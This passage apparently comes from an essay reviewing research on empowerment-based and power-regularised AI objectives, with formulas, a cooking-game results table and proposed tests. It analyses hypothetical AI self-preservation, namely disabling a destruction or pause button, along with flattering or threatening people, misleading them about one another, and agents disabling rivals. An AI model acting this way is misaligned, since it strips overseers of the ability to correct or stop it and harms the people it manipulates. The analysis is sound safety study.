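These assistants weren't seeking power for themselves, and their training gave them no reason to want power over the bystander for its own sake. But an assistant rewarded for its user's empowerment has a reason to seek power over others on the user's behalf. It would want reliable followers for its user, just as an agent that maximised its own empowerment would want them for itself, and it could flatter or threaten people to get them. The bystanders in these grids couldn't take orders, so the experiment did not test this. Researchers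 could test it by letting the user send the bystander signals and checking whether the assistant froze the bystander to punish disobedience.

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander, a much larger share than in the main experiment. With the summed reward, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum also counts each bit of empowerment equally, whoever has it, so an assistant could take a bystander's last bit to give the user two more.

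### Weighing everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective that resists such trades. They first measure each person's power as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve g if that were their goal, and the sum covers all the goals they might have. V allows for people's mistakes and limited knowledge, so somebody in front of the encrypting box would have little power, because they couldn't work out which action served which goal. Setting ζ above 1 makes the measure averse to risk. With a ζ of 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has none.

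The AI's reward at each step then combines everybody's power:

U = −(Σ 2^(−ξW))^η

With ξ set to 1, a person with no power contributes 1 to the sum, a person with one bit contributes 1/2, and a person with two bits contributes 1/4. The AI acts to keep the sum small. Taking away somebody's last bit adds 1/2, and giving more power to one other person who already has at least one bit always subtracts less than 1/2. Heitzig and Potham choose ξ for this reason. Setting η above 1 also discourages the AI from giving people much less power at one time in exchange for more at another.

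The protection is weaker when several others would gain. Suppose three people have one bit each, so the sum is 1.5. If the AI takes one person's bit and raises the other two to three bits each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, which the AI prefers. A larger ξ would prevent this trade, but for any fixed ξ, gains to enough people can outweigh one person's loss.

The design gives the AI a reason to give up some of its own freedom. When it predicts what people will do, it assumes that they expect the worst of any action it hasn't ruled out. It can therefore empower them by making commitments, such as to do one task if they press the first button and another if they press the second. An agent maximising its own empowerment would normally avoid such commitments, because they limit what it can do later. The AI would also ask people to confirm their orders. In one example, it asks a patient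 person who makes mistakes 10% of the time twice before acting.

But the AI would still have a reason to keep itself running. If a person can reach eight goals with its help and two without it, destroying it would reduce their power from three bits to one. Heitzig and Potham expect it to disable a button that destroys it unless people are very unlikely to press it, and perhaps even a pause button if it considers itself very useful. They also expect that it might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can use. It might also mislead people about one another when accurate beliefs would leave them with less power. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure these effects are undesirable, since the AI would cause them only when doing so increased people's total power. But the AI estimates that total itself, and people who disagreed with its estimate might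 be unable to pause it.

They suggest making people less dependent on the AI by having it assume that it might break down. This would change the calculation for Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper. Suppose the leader has one bit of choice when the door is open and none when it is shut, and γ is 0.99. If the helper expects a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, fitting the wedge is worthwhile even if it takes 34 steps.

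The only experiment so far had one person and one robot in a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go. This is encouraging, but it adds little to what Franzmeyer and colleagues had shown, and an experiment with one person can't test whether the robot would avoid inequality. A proper test would need a working pause button and at least three people, so that the AI could help two at the expense of the third. If the AI disabled the button more often as its help became more valuable, that would show that an objective that values only human power can still produce a drive for self-preservation.

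### Limiting what one agent can do to another

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, try to prevent any agent from having much power over its teammates. They define the power of agent j over agent i as

P(i, j) = R(i) − R(i, j)

where R(i) is the total reward i can expect if everyone behaves as usual, and R(i, j) is what it can expect if j does its worst for a single step. With two agents, each then maximises

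task reward − λ × ΣP(i, j)

where the sum covers every step, and λ sets how much reward the agent will give up to be less exposed. With more agents, they use the average power that the others have over it.

In Li and Dennis's simplest example, an agent can work in a way that earns 3 but lets its partner reduce this to 0, or in a way that earns 2 whatever the partner does. The first option is worth 3 − 3λ and the second is worth 2, so the agent should choose the second if λ is above 1/3. Li and Dennis also prove that every finite game has a set of policies from which no agent would want to depart under this objective. They do so by showing that the objective is equivalent to ordinary reward in a game where, with probability λ, an adversary takes control of one of the other agents for one step.

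One experiment used a cooking game with two cooks, one supplying onions and the other tomatoes. Each soup needed three of the same ingredient. The cooks shared a pot nearby, and each also had a private pot further away. They could make nine soups in the time available if one used the shared pot and the other a private one, or eight if both used their private pots. However, one wrong ingredient would spoil the soup in the shared pot. In a second version, mixing ingredients caused an explosion and a loss of 100,000 points. One training method subtracted a penalty for power directly from the reward, and the other occasionally replaced a cook's action with sabotage.

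| Game and training | Team reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, task reward only | 105 | 217 | 204 |
| Soup, direct penalty | 94 | 86 | 77 |
| Soup, occasional sabotage | 94 | 118 | 71 |
| Explosion, task reward only | 105 | 140,000 | 242,000 |
| Explosion, direct penalty | 94 | 138 | 132 |
| Explosion, occasional sabotage | 105 | 297,000 | 78,000 |

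The direct penalty reduced the cooks' reward by about a tenth. It also reduced their power over each other by about 60% in the soup game and almost eliminated the risk of disaster in the explosion game. Training with sabotage failed in the explosion game, where λ was only 0.0001. At that rate, sabotage occurs in about 1% of games, so the cooks rarely had a chance to learn from it.

This design reduces the opportunity for leverage without changing what agents want. A cook with a motive to threaten its partner would have little leverage, because the partner has its own pot. But each agent is penalized only for the power that others have over it, and it can avoid the penalty by disabling them. In *Gathering*, where agents compete for apples, once an agent has been hit, the next shot can remove it from the game. Its rival therefore has power over it even when there are plenty of apples for both,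 and the penalty could give the agent a reason to fire first. Li and Dennis tested learning agents only in games where everyone had the same reward, so this problem had little chance to appear.

Training agents in *Gathering* with and without the penalty would show whether it makes them more aggressive. The researchers could also penalise each agent for its own power over others, by subtracting λP(j, i) instead of λP(i, j). This second penalty would give the bug-fixing agent a reason to turn down the right to block its colleagues' fixes. It would also give the agent a reason to avoid prestige, because colleagues who adopt its patches unchecked could lose a great deal from one bad patch. The agent might prefer that they keep checking its work, though every fix would then take longer to release.
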